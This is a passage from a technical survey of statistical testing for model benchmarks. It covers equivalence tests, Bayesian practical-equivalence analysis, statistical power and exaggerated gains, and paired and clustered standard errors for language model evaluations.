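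One argument for counting only significant results is that raw counts treat chance differences as wins. A lead of one question counts as much as a lead of a hundred, and two equally good models will split 13 datasets 8 to 5 or more unevenly 58% of the time. A raw count is therefore unreliable on its own. The objection is weaker against the sign test, which accounts for chance by calculating how often a split at least as uneven as the observed one would occur if every win were random. But the sign test only assesses the datasets together, so a researcher who wants to name the ones on which D is better still has to test them individually.

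Neither count measures how much better D is, but a pooled estimate does. D's 13 leads average 0.80 points, with a standard deviation of 0.93. Dividing that standard deviation by √13 gives a standard error of 0.26. The 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 1.4 points (with only 13 observations, the multiplier is 2.18 instead of 1.96), and the p-value is 0.009. Taken together, the 13 ties are good evidence that D leads, probably by a small margin.

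Demšar distrusted averages because scores on different datasets may not be comparable and because one extreme result can dominate. If D's largest lead were 20 points instead of 1.8, the average would rise to 2.2 points, but its p-value would also rise, to 0.17, because the leads would vary much more. The Wilcoxon p-value would stay at 0.013. An average makes most sense when the datasets measure similar things on the same scale.

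### How many datasets show a real effect

A pooled average can also hide whether a method is better on nearly every dataset or only on a few. In *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to estimate the number of datasets on which one method is truly better. Simply counting the significant results does not control the risk of overestimating this number. When they simulated two equally good methods on 100 independent datasets, the count was too high in 96% of 1,000 runs.

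Their method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. To claim a real effect on at least u of N datasets, a researcher sets aside the u − 1 smallest p-values and tests whether the rest could all be due to chance, as they could be if fewer than u effects were real. For independent datasets, the test multiplies the sum of the logarithms of the remaining p-values by −2 and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2(N − u + 1) degrees of freedom. The researcher raises u one step at a time until the result is no longer significant. The probability of overstating the number of datasets with a real effect is at most 5%.

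Dror and colleagues applied this to two parsers, Mate and Redshift, on seven kinds of English text. Mate scored higher on all seven, but only two differences were significant. Setting aside the four smallest p-values leaves 0.097, 0.098 and 0.166. None is significant alone, but combined they give a p-value of 0.045, so Mate was better on at least five of the seven. The test for at least six gives 0.083, which isn't significant. This is Demšar's argument about the 1,000 datasets on a realistic scale. However, the method doesn't show which five datasets they are. A procedure that also limits the chance of including a wrong dataset identified only one.

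Overlapping datasets require a more cautious version, which multiplies the smallest remaining p-value by the number of p-values that remain. In a comparison of two programs that classify product reviews as positive or negative, 12 test setups shared four sets of reviews. Ten of the 12 results were significant, but the cautious version supported only six. Language model benchmarks often overlap in content too, so the cautious version is usually safer.

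In one of their examples, they compared two programs that label parts of speech in 23 languages and reported that the newer one was better in at least 16. They named six languages in which its advantage was clearest, but in their own table it scored lower in three of those (Tamil, Basque and Indonesian). The p-values apparently reflected differences in either direction, whereas counting wins requires one-sided p-values that all test whether the same program is better.

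### Testing for equality

All these methods test for a difference, and failing to find one does not show that the models are equal. With 140 discordant questions, the difference between models A (70%) and B (72%) is not statistically significant, but the data are still compatible with a 4.3-point lead for B.

An equivalence test can provide evidence that two models are practically equal. The researcher first chooses an equivalence margin m, a difference too small to matter. The null hypothesis is now that the true difference is at least m in one direction or the other. The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests:

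1. Test whether B's true lead is greater than −m. This requires (observed lead + m)/standard error to exceed 1.645.
2. Test whether B's true lead is less than +m. This requires (m − observed lead)/standard error to exceed 1.645.
3. Declare the models equivalent only if both tests succeed.

Each test has a 5% error rate, and the procedure gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and +m. For A and B, that interval runs from 0.1 to 3.9 points. With a margin of 3 points, the procedure does not establish that they are equivalent, and McNemar's test finds no significant difference, so the data are inconclusive.

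Proving equivalence takes many questions. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number needed to have an 80% chance of success when the models are truly equal. If d is the share of discordant questions,

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d/m²

Models are often compressed so that they need less computing power to run. On the benchmark MMLU, a compressed model and its original typically disagreed on 14% of questions. At that rate, testing whether the compressed model is as good as the original to within a margin of 2 points requires 2,164 questions, and a margin of 1 point requires 8,656. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found none with a numerical margin stated in advance.

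Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, set an equivalence margin in advance, at 0.3 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Kaplan ran a language model on 220 prompts, both normally and with several methods for making it faster or cheaper, and had another model rate the answers. Four of seven comparisons met the margin: two controls with no true difference, a version with its weights stored at 4-bit precision, and a relaxed form of a method in which a smaller model drafts the text. A 3-bit version failed. It lost only 0.1 points on arithmetic word problems but 1.1 on multi-step mathematics, so even a successful equivalence test on a pooled score would not guarantee equivalence on each kind of task.

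Whether two models count as equivalent can depend on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared variants of one language model design by their prediction error. With a margin of 0.02, five of ten pairs were equivalent, and with 0.03 all ten were. A researcher who chose the margin after seeing the results could have reported either number.

A wide margin also makes equivalence easy to show. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, allowed a 10-point difference between a model's scores in the two languages. All 12 models tested for equivalence passed, including four for which McNemar's test found a significant difference of up to 4.8 points. Such a difference can be real but too small to matter, and no statistical test can determine whether 4.8 points is too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026)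 instead reported the smallest margin that each result would satisfy, so readers can apply their own margin.

### The region of practical equivalence

Ten years after recommending the Wilcoxon and Friedman tests, Demšar joined three other researchers in calling for the field to abandon significance testing. In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) argued that researchers want to know the probability that one method is better, which a p-value does not give.

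They also argued that the usual null hypothesis is practically always false, because no two classifiers have exactly the same accuracy. Enough data will therefore make even a trivial difference significant. They compared naive Bayes with a refinement of it called AODE on a hepatitis dataset. The difference was well under one point, but it became significant as the p-value fell from 0.077 with 15 repeated measurements to 0.048 with all 100.

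They also complained that a test's result depends on which comparisons the analyst planned to make. With five classifiers, an analyst who plans to compare one with the other four corrects for four comparisons, while an analyst who plans to compare every pair corrects for ten, so the two can reach different conclusions from the same data.

Their alternative is a Bayesian analysis that produces a probability distribution for the true difference. The analyst defines a region of practical equivalence, which for classifiers they set at differences of up to 1 point in either direction. The share of the distribution above the region is the probability that one method is practically better, the share below it is the probability that it is practically worse, and the share inside is the probability that the two are practically equivalent.

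For models C and D, a simple version of this analysis starts from a deliberately uninformative assumption and uses only the 13 leads. It gives a 23% probability that D's average lead exceeds 1 point, a 77% probability that the models are within 1 point of each other, and almost no chance that D is worse by more than 1 point. D is almost certainly better than C (99.5% probability), but probably not by enough to matter.

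Benavoli and colleagues compared five classifiers in pairs on 54 datasets, for 540 comparisons in total. They drew a conclusion whenever one of the three probabilities exceeded 95%:

| Significance test | Practically different | Practically equivalent | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant (199) | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant (341) | 0 | 74 | 267 |

Only 74 of the statistical ties (22%) were shown to be practical ties, and more than half of those came from a single pair, a decision-tree program and a slight variant of it. Across all 54 datasets, the Wilcoxon test found a highly significant difference between these two, while the Bayesian version of the test gave a probability of essentially 100% that they were practically equivalent.

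They also pooled the results with a hierarchical model, which assumes that the true differences on individual datasets vary around a common average and estimates both that average and the amount of variation. The model gives noisy results less influence and pulls extreme ones toward the average. This can change the conclusion, as it did when they compared AODE with a decision tree. The Bayesian signed-rank test, which ignores the noise within each dataset, gave a 91% probability in favor of AODE. The hierarchical model gave 46%, with 51% for practical equivalence.

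Much of Benavoli and colleagues' case is against the way researchers use significance tests. Defenders of the tests can reasonably answer that a confidence interval shows the size and uncertainty of a difference, and that an equivalence test replaces the implausible hypothesis of exact equality with a margin. The Bayesian arithmetic often adds little. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that, with a suitable starting assumption, their distribution for a single dataset is numerically the same as the one used in the ordinary test. In that case their 95% rule for equivalence is slightly stricter than the two one-sided tests, because it limits the total probability outside the equivalence margin to 5%, while the tests allow up to 5% on each side.

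Most of the improvement therefore comes from stating what size of difference matters, which either approach can do. The Bayesian result is easier to interpret, but it depends on the starting assumption and does not by itself guarantee a particular rate of false positives. In both approaches, the analyst chooses the margin. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) also uses a margin of 1 point and notes that no limits are uniquely correct.

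## Statistical power and exaggerated small gains (2018 to 2020)

In the late 2010s, most experimental papers in natural language processing still reported no significance test. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2018), in *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing*, went through the 2017 papers of a leading conference, ACL, and of a journal in the same field, TACL:

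| | ACL | TACL |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with experiments | 180 | 33 |
| Reported a significance test | 63 | 18 |
| Reported a test but did not name it | 21 | 3 |
| Named an unsuitable test | 6 | 0 |
| Named a suitable test | 36 | 15 |

Only one conference paper in five named a suitable test, and just 3 of the 110 ACL papers that used several datasets corrected for multiple comparisons.

Dror and colleagues counted a test as unsuitable in three situations: a t-test on a metric that is not an average, a t-test on right-or-wrong answers, and a bootstrap on a small test set. The rule about right-or-wrong answers is strict, since a paired t-test and the plain form of McNemar's test both give a p-value of 0.09 in the 70% against 72% example with 140 discordant questions, and will nearly always agree with this many questions. Leaving out significance tests was a much bigger problem than using unsuitable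 ones.

In the ACL count, 35% of papers reported a test, compared with 16.0% in the later review by Bean and colleagues. That review covered only papers that introduced benchmarks, while the ACL count covered any paper that compared methods, so the lower figure doesn't show that practice got worse.

Even a suitable test is of little use if the test set is too small to show the difference the researcher is looking for.

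### Power and the number of questions

Power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size. It rises with the size of the difference and the number of questions, and falls as the share of questions that only one model answers correctly grows. By convention, researchers aim for at least 80% and call a test with less power underpowered.

The number of questions needed follows from the standard error. Suppose B's true lead over A is δ, and a share d of all questions of this kind is discordant. B's score minus A's is +1 or −1 on each discordant question and 0 on the rest. This difference averages δ and its square averages d, so its variance is d − δ². Over n questions, the observed lead has a standard error of √((d − δ²)/n).

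A lead is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Observed leads form a bell curve around δ, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its center. For 80% power, that point has to coincide with the significance threshold, so δ must equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

n = 2.80² × (d − δ²)/δ²

Detecting a true 2-point gain therefore takes about 2,740 questions when 14% are discordant and about 1,170 when 6% are. With 1,000 questions, the power is about 40% at the 14% rate and 74% at the 6% rate. Detecting a true 1-point gain takes about 11,000 questions at the 14% rate and 4,700 at the 6% rate.

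The same formula gives the minimum detectable difference, the smallest true difference that a benchmark of a given size detects with the chosen power. For 80% power it is about 2.80 × √(d/n):

| Questions | 14% discordant | 6% discordant |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.3 points | 2.2 points |
| 4,000 | 1.7 points | 1.1 points |
| 12,032 (the size of MMLU-Pro) | 1.0 points | 0.6 points |

These values are 43% larger than the smallest observed leads that would be significant. If a model's true lead equaled the significance threshold, the observed lead would fall below the threshold on half of all test sets, so the power would be only 50%.

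### Why weak tests exaggerate

Low power also distorts significant results. With 1,000 questions, 14% of them discordant, the standard error is 1.18 points and only gaps above about 2.3 points are significant. If B's true lead is 1 point, its observed lead is significant only when chance adds at least another 1.3 points, so every significant lead for B is more than twice the true lead.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, proposed two measures of this problem. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant results divided by the true effect. The Type S error rate (S for sign) is the share of significant results that point in the wrong direction. With a standard error of 1.18 points, their method gives:

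| True lead (points) | Power | Average significant gap (points) | Exaggeration ratio | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 2.8 | 5.6 | 12% |
| 1.0 | 14% | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2% |
| 2.0 | 40% | 3.1 | 1.6 | under 0.1% |
| 3.3 | 80% | 3.7 | 1.1 | almost never |

The average gap among significant results hardly changes as the true lead rises from 0.5 to 2 points. A reader who sees a significant 3-point gain on this benchmark therefore learns little about where in that range the true lead falls.

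The exaggeration comes from reporting only the significant results. The test itself is unbiased, because the observed leads average out to the true lead over all possible sets of questions.

To estimate the exaggeration, a researcher needs a plausible estimate of the true effect from outside the study. Gelman and Carlin examined a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child, with a p-value of 0.015. Earlier research on sex ratios suggested a true difference well below 1 point. Even if it were 1 point, significant results from a survey of this size would overstate it eightfold on average, and 19% of them would show a difference in the wrong direction.

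Publishing only the best variant of a model has a similar effect, even when nobody runs a significance test. Suppose a team builds ten variants, each truly 1 point better than the old model, and publishes the one with the highest score. If the errors in the ten measured leads were independent, the published lead would average 2.8 points. The errors are correlated because the variants answer the same questions, and with a correlation of 0.5 the average would be 2.3 points. At that correlation, ten variants with no true gain would produce an average published lead of 1.3 points. Testing the chosen variant on fresh questions removes this bias.

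Ron Kohavi, a specialist in online experiments, calls this the winner's curse. *A graphical exploration of power, type S, and type M errors*, by varunprajan, quotes a passage in which Kohavi applies the term to both low power and repeated testing. An experimenter who gets lucky ends up with an inflated estimate.

Some methodologists think warnings about low power go too far. The Association for Psychological Science's *Powerful Myths* disputes the common belief that a significant result from a low-powered test is probably a fluke. Low power doesn't raise a test's false-alarm rate, but it does raise the share of significant results that are false alarms. If half of all attempted improvements did nothing and the other half added 1 point, about 27% of the significant results in the example above would be false alarms. With 80% power, about 6% would be. In both cases, a significant result is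 more likely to be a real improvement than a fluke, though that could change if real improvements were much rarer.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a reply to Gelman and Carlin, argues that their two measures help little in designing a study or interpreting its results. It recommends testing against a minimum effect instead of zero. In the example, evidence of a gain above 1 point would require an observed lead of about 3.3 points, using the same 1.96 standard errors. The paper also recommends reporting the critical effect size, the smallest observed difference that would be significant, which here is 2.3 points. This number is easy to report beside a score and doesn't require a guess about the true effect. However, it doesn't show how far to discount a significant gain, which still requires an outside estimate.

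### The power of published comparisons

Card, Henderson and colleagues, in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), estimated how much power language researchers' experiments typically had. They did it by simulation, which works for any metric and any test:

1. Assume a true difference between the models and whatever else the test depends on. For McNemar's test, that is the share of questions on which the models agree.
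2. Generate a random set of results of the planned size from these assumptions.
3. Run the test and record whether it finds a significant difference in the right direction.
4. Repeat thousands of times. The share of successes is the power.

In Card and colleagues' worked example, a new model is truly 2 points better than the old one, the two disagree on 10% of questions, and the test set has 500 questions. The simulated power was only about 25%, and significant results exaggerated the gain by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 questions, they estimated nearly 80% power and an exaggeration factor of 1.1. The formula above gives a slightly higher power of 29% for 500 questions, possibly because exact and continuity-corrected versions of McNemar's test have somewhat less power than the plain version.

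They then turned to GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks that researchers used to rank models at the time. They collected 57 claims of a new best result from 14 papers, most of which had not reported a significance test. To estimate how often two models agree, they used the answers of ten leading models and fitted a line:

expected agreement = 0.414 + 0.582 × (lower accuracy) − 0.466 × (accuracy gap)

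For models at 91% and 92%, this gives 94% agreement, so 6% of questions are discordant. Strong models disagree less because they make fewer errors. The line fitted the GLUE data very closely, and a similar one worked for SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test.

With these estimates, they calculated the minimum detectable difference for a model competing with the best one in May 2020:

| Dataset | Questions | Best accuracy | Minimum detectable difference (points) | Average claimed gain (points) |
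|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 94.5% | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 92.0% | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 97.2% | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 91.7% | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 97.5% | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| MNLI, matched | 9,796 | 91.6% | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 9,847 | 91.3% | 0.68 | 1.29 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 91.0% | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 8,862 | 90.7% | 0.56 | 2.23 |

(For SQuAD 2.0, the last column is the average improvement on its public ranking.)

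On the three smallest datasets, the average claimed gain was well below what the test set could reliably detect. Card and colleagues suggested expanding MRPC and SST-2 or no longer using them to compare models.

The larger datasets look adequately powered in this table, but the averages include big early gains from models such as BERT (2018). By May 2020 the gains were much smaller. The top model on GLUE led the runner-up by 0.2 points on matched MNLI and 0.8 on RTE, both below the minimum detectable difference. QNLI was the only one of the eight GLUE datasets where the gap was clearly above that minimum. Researchers also chose which observed gains to highlight, so the true gains were probably smaller than the claimed ones.

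Card and colleagues predicted the size of each past gain from the other claims. By this estimate, only 46% of the 57 claims came from comparisons with at least 80% power. About 51% would have been significant, and 37% would have met both criteria. These figures are rough because the researchers had to estimate the discordant share in each comparison and their predictions of the gains were far from exact. The figures also apply to one dataset at a time, so a model with small gains on all eight datasets could still have a convincing lead overall, as the pooled tests in the previous section show.

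Card and colleagues could check power predictions directly on SQuAD 2.0, because its organizers had every model's answers on both a validation set and the final test set. They compared 143 submissions with the best earlier model. For 19 of them, the improvement on the validation set was large enough to predict at least 80% power on the test set, and 14 of those 19 (74%) were significantly better there, which is close to the predicted rate. Only 3 of the other 124 were significantly better. Validation results are therefore a practical way to plan a comparison, unless a model has been tuned so heavily on the validation set that its score there is inflated.

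Card and colleagues estimated that a typical machine translation test set of 2,000 sentences gives about 75% power to detect a difference of 1 BLEU point. They measured how much the difference in BLEU changed when they swapped the two systems' translations of a single sentence, then simulated test sets with the same pattern of changes. The estimate is based on four pairs of English-to-German systems, so it may not hold for other languages. Power would be much lower for gains well below 1 point, as Koehn's bootstrap experiment had already suggested.

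Studies that asked people to rate generated text had even less statistical power. Of 117 comparisons at a 2019 conference, 69% used 100 or fewer items, and the most common number of raters per item was three. If raters and items varied as much as in most of the datasets that Card and colleagues examined, three raters and 100 items would give adequate power only to detect differences of about 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

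### How many questions a displayed gap would need

Adjacent models in public rankings often differ by only a fraction of a point. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) asks how many questions it would take to detect a gap of the displayed size with 80% power. The resolution ratio, q, is the benchmark's actual number of questions divided by this required number. Kotawala calls a gap resolved if q is at least 1.

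Kotawala compared five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Of the 40 comparisons, 11 were unresolved: all seven with gaps of up to 2 points and four of the ten with gaps between 2 and 5 points.

Among the top ten models on a later version's MMLU-Pro ranking, four of the nine pairs of neighbors were unresolved despite the 12,032 questions. Five of the nine pairs show how much the requirement varies:

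| Ranks compared | Gap (points) | Discordant questions | Questions needed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 1.73 | 360 | 778 | below 0.001 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 3,134 | 5,787 | below 0.001 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 1,471 | 13,086 | 0.007 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.10 | 52 | 34,092 | 0.10 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.08 | 2,888 | about 2.7 million | 0.85 |

The first two pairs have nearly the same gap, but one needs seven times as many questions because its models disagree much more often.

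Models separated by an "unresolved" gap may still differ. The gap between ranks 8 and 9 is clearly significant, but a new set of 12,032 questions would have slightly less than an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size. The result was closer on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, where Gemma-7B led Llama-3-8B by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. The plain McNemar test gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test 0.054. Detecting a gap of this size with 80% power would take 20,255 questions, about twice as many as the benchmark has.

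The number of unresolved pairs on MMLU-Pro also depends on whether its questions are independent. When Kotawala treated the benchmark's 14 subjects as clusters, meaning groups of questions whose results tend to vary together, that number rose from four to six. The model ranked fourth led the fifth by 6.6 points, mainly because of a few subjects, and the number of questions needed to resolve that pair rose from 433 to 13,621. This correction makes sense for a claim about subjects that the benchmark doesn't cover, but it is too cautious for one about new questions in the same 14 subjects.

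Other researchers have applied power calculations to their own benchmarks. For *Music I Care About* (2026), which generates questions to test how well models perceive music, the smallest detectable gap fell from 30 points with 15 questions to 6 points with 300 and 2 points with 1,500. Each test used ten random samples of the stated size, so a single sample would detect only larger gaps.

Differences between models are harder to detect in safety tests because the failures they count are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculated the power of eight sets of prompts to distinguish a model that gives unsafe answers 1% of the time from one that does so 0.5% of the time. Power ranged from 14.9% with 250 prompts to 59.3% with 2,100. Reaching 80% would take about 3,679 prompts for each model with a one-sided test, or 4,670 with a two-sided one. This calculation treats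 the two models' results as independent, so a paired test could need fewer prompts if the models fail on the same ones. The same prompt sets may still be large enough for other purposes, such as showing that a single model's rate of unsafe answers is below some limit.

### Power calculated from the observed result

A power calculation needs an assumed true difference. If researchers use the difference they just observed, the calculation only restates the p-value. A result with a p-value of 0.05 always has an observed power of about 50%, and a higher p-value always means lower observed power. Gelman and Carlin add that researchers often use such calculations to explain away results that were not significant, as if low power showed that they had missed a real effect.

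Kotawala warns against using observed power to argue that a ranking is true or false. The resolution ratio, q, is also calculated from the observed gap, and Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair it contains no more information than the p-value, because q is the squared z-score divided by 7.85. The ratio is meant to express the result as a number of questions, which helps someone decide how large a benchmark should be.

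Even then, the required number of questions is only as reliable as the gap used to calculate it. Suppose a true 1-point lead appears as a significant 2.9-point lead, the average in the example with 14% discordant questions. A benchmark designer using the observed gap would calculate that 1,300 questions are enough, when detecting the true lead takes about 11,000. The designer can avoid this error by choosing the smallest gain worth detecting before seeing any scores and using that in the formula.

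## Error bars designed for language model benchmarks (2024)

Researchers had developed most of these tests for classifiers, parsers and translation programs. In November 2024, Miller, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, adapted such methods, which were already standard in other sciences, to language model benchmarks. On these benchmarks, several questions may share a source, an answer may earn partial credit, and the same model may answer differently on each run.

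Miller's premise is that a benchmark's questions are a random draw from an infinite, unseen population of possible questions. The premise is an idealization, since few benchmark makers sample at random, but it allows a score to serve as an estimate of the underlying skill. Miller then splits the score s on each question into two parts:

s = x + ε

Here x is the average score the model would get if it answered that question many times, and ε is the random deviation of a single answer's score from x. If a model gets a question right on 80% of runs, x is 0.8, and ε is +0.2 after a right answer and −0.8 after a wrong one. Differences in x between questions produce data noise, and ε produces prediction noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) measured both across many benchmarks and pairs of models.

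### Scores with partial credit

For any kind of score, the standard error of the average is the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by the square root of their number:

standard error = √(Σ(s − s̄)²/(n − 1))/√n

where s̄ is the average score. When every score is 0 or 1, this is practically the same as the coin-toss formula for accuracy. The general version also works for measures such as F1, which gives partial credit to an answer that shares some words with the stored one.

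Suppose a model averages 70% on 1,000 questions. If every score is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is 0.46 and the standard error is 1.45 points. If graders give partial credit and the standard deviation is 0.30, the standard error is 0.95 points. The coin-toss formula would still give 1.45 points, because it uses only the average. Zeros and ones vary more than any other scores between 0 and 1 with the same average, so the coin-toss formula can make an interval too wide but not too narrow, as long as the questions are independent.

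Miller found this mistake in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 models, which used the coin-toss formula even for fractional scores, where it overstates the error. The report was unusual in printing 95% intervals at all. Meta acknowledged that scores do not exactly follow a bell curve, but found in preliminary bootstrap experiments that the approximation was good for discrete metrics. It also described the intervals as a lower bound on the real variation, since the choice of questions is not the only source of chance.

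The formula also has a problem with extreme scores. Two of the Llama 3 models scored 100.0 ± 0.0 on a biology exam of about two dozen questions, which would mean there was no uncertainty. Miller's general formula gives the same result, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) objects to such approximations on small benchmarks.

### The paired standard error

To compare two models, Miller subtracts one model's score from the other's on every question and applies the same formula to the differences. The result can also be calculated from the two separate standard errors and the correlation r between the models' scores:

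standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

In the example comparing scores of 70% and 72%, with 140 discordant questions and a correlation of 0.66, this formula gives a standard error of 1.18 points, the same as the calculation from the number of discordant questions.

Miller recommends that technical reports give the score difference, its paired standard error, and the correlation for each pair of models. Readers could then check a claimed lead without seeing the answers to individual questions.

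Miller's worked example understates the benefit of pairing. It assumes two models whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives each a variance of 1/12, and a correlation of 0.5. The unpaired difference has a variance of 1/6 per question. Miller gives the paired variance as 1/9, a reduction of one third, but that would require a correlation of 1/3. At a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is 1/24. Subtracting twice that from 1/6, as the paper's formula requires, leaves 1/12, which is half the unpaired variance.

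Pairing removes only the noise that the two models share, so it doesn't remove the randomness in each model's answers, which is independent of the other's. Suppose two models have the same chance of success as each other on every question, and those chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. If each model answers each question once, the correlation between their scores is only 1/3. If each answers ten times and the scores are averaged, the correlation rises to 0.83.

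### Questions that share a source

All these formulas assume independent questions, an assumption that fails when several questions share a reading passage. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, a technique from the social sciences:

clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄))

The sum covers every pair of different questions i and j in the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders. If a model tends to do well or badly on a whole cluster, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

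Suppose a benchmark has two passages with two questions each, and a model gets both questions right on the first passage and both wrong on the second. The average is 0.5, and the coin-toss formula gives a standard error of 0.25. Within each passage, the two deviations from the average have the same sign, so their product is +0.25. Including these products raises the standard error to 0.35, the same as for two independent questions, because the second question on each passage added no information.

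Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three real benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM contains 250 grade-school math problems in ten languages each. The last column converts the ratio into the number of independent questions that would give the same precision:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
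|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has far more questions than RACE-H but measures these models less precisely. It has about 16 questions per passage, compared with three or four for RACE-H.

Miller concluded that Llama 3's intervals on reading comprehension were probably too narrow, because Meta had not allowed for clustering. On DROP, the largest Llama 3 model scored 84.8 ± 0.7, Gemini Ultra 82.4 ± 0.8 and GPT-4 80.9 ± 0.8. By these intervals, a lead of about 1.1 points is significant in an unpaired test. If clustering widened the intervals by the same factor of 3.05, a lead would have to reach about 3.2 points. Llama's lead over GPT-4 would still be significant, but its lead over Gemini Ultra would not. This check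 is rough because DROP gives partial credit, so Meta's intervals were probably too wide in that respect, and because a paired test could detect smaller leads.

### Galleon and Dreadnought

Miller combines these corrections in an example with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. A company wants to choose one of them for coding and mathematics, and tests both on three real benchmarks: MATH, a set of mathematics problems; HumanEval, a set of programming tasks; and MGSM. All the scores are invented:

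| Benchmark | Questions | Galleon | Dreadnought | Galleon's lead (paired standard error) | 95% interval | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 65.5% | 63.0% | +2.5 (0.7) | +1.2 to +3.8 | 0.50 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 83.6% | 86.7% | −3.1 (2.1) | −7.2 to +1.0 | 0.64 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 75.3% | 78.0% | −2.7 (1.7) | −6.1 to +0.7 | 0.37 |

Dreadnought scores higher than Galleon on two of the three benchmarks, both by wider margins than Galleon's lead on MATH. But only the MATH difference is statistically significant.

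Dreadnought's leads on HumanEval and MGSM are not statistically significant, for different reasons. HumanEval has only 164 tasks, so a 3.1-point lead could easily be due to chance. MGSM has many questions, but each problem appears in ten languages, so the questions are not independent. Without the correction for clustering, the paired standard error on MGSM would be about 0.95 points at the same correlation, and Dreadnought's lead would be clearly significant.

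The data show that Galleon is better on MATH-style problems but leave the overall choice open. Miller goes too far in writing that a careful analyst would tend to reverse the first impression and favor Galleon. The intervals are still consistent with Dreadnought leading by 7 points on HumanEval and 6 on MGSM, and a company that mainly needs a programming assistant learns little from MATH. The simple average of the three differences puts Dreadnought ahead by 1.1 points, with a standard error of 0.9.

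Evaluators no longer have to program most of these calculations themselves. Inspect, an evaluation program from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), can calculate clustered standard errors and confidence intervals and average repeated answers, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*. However, its list of built-in metrics doesn't include a paired comparison. The documentation suggests checking whether two models' confidence intervals overlap, which can miss a significant difference.

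### Answering each question several times

The total variance of a model's average score is the sum of the two kinds of noise:

variance = (data noise + prediction noise)/n

Adding more questions reduces both prediction noise and data noise. If the number of questions is fixed, the evaluator can have the model answer each one K times and use the average as its score on that question. This divides the prediction noise by K but leaves the data noise unchanged.

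Miller's example again assumes that the model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The data noise is then 1/12 per question and the prediction noise 1/6. On 1,000 questions, repeated answers have this effect:

| Answers per question | Variance compared with one answer | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 67% | 1.29 |
| 4 | 50% | 1.12 |
| 6 | 44% | 1.05 |
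| 10 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Unlimited | 33% | 0.91 |

The first few answers provide most of the benefit. Miller recommends choosing K large enough that the remaining prediction noise is much smaller than the data noise, since more answers would then make little difference.

The evaluator must average the answers to each question before calculating the standard error, because repeated answers to the same question are not independent. With ten answers to each of 100 questions, the correct standard error under the same assumptions is 3.2 points, while treating all 1,000 answers as separate questions would give 1.6. New questions therefore reduce the standard error more than repeated answers do at the same cost.

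For some multiple-choice tests, the evaluator can eliminate prediction noise. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before it chooses one. If the model must answer immediately, the evaluator can use the probability of the correct letter as the score. A model that gives the correct letter a probability of 0.8 scores 0.8 on that question, which is the average it would reach over unlimited attempts.

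This does not work when the model reasons in writing first, as many companies' models now do, because the final probability depends on that reasoning. Access to the probabilities is also limited. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users quote an error message stating that reasoning models do not support log probabilities. For such models, the practical choice is to generate several answers to each question.

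### Why lowering the temperature is a poor remedy

Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature just to reduce noise. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses its next token, and at 0 it always takes the most probable one. An evaluator might therefore lower it to try to make the model answer the same way every time.

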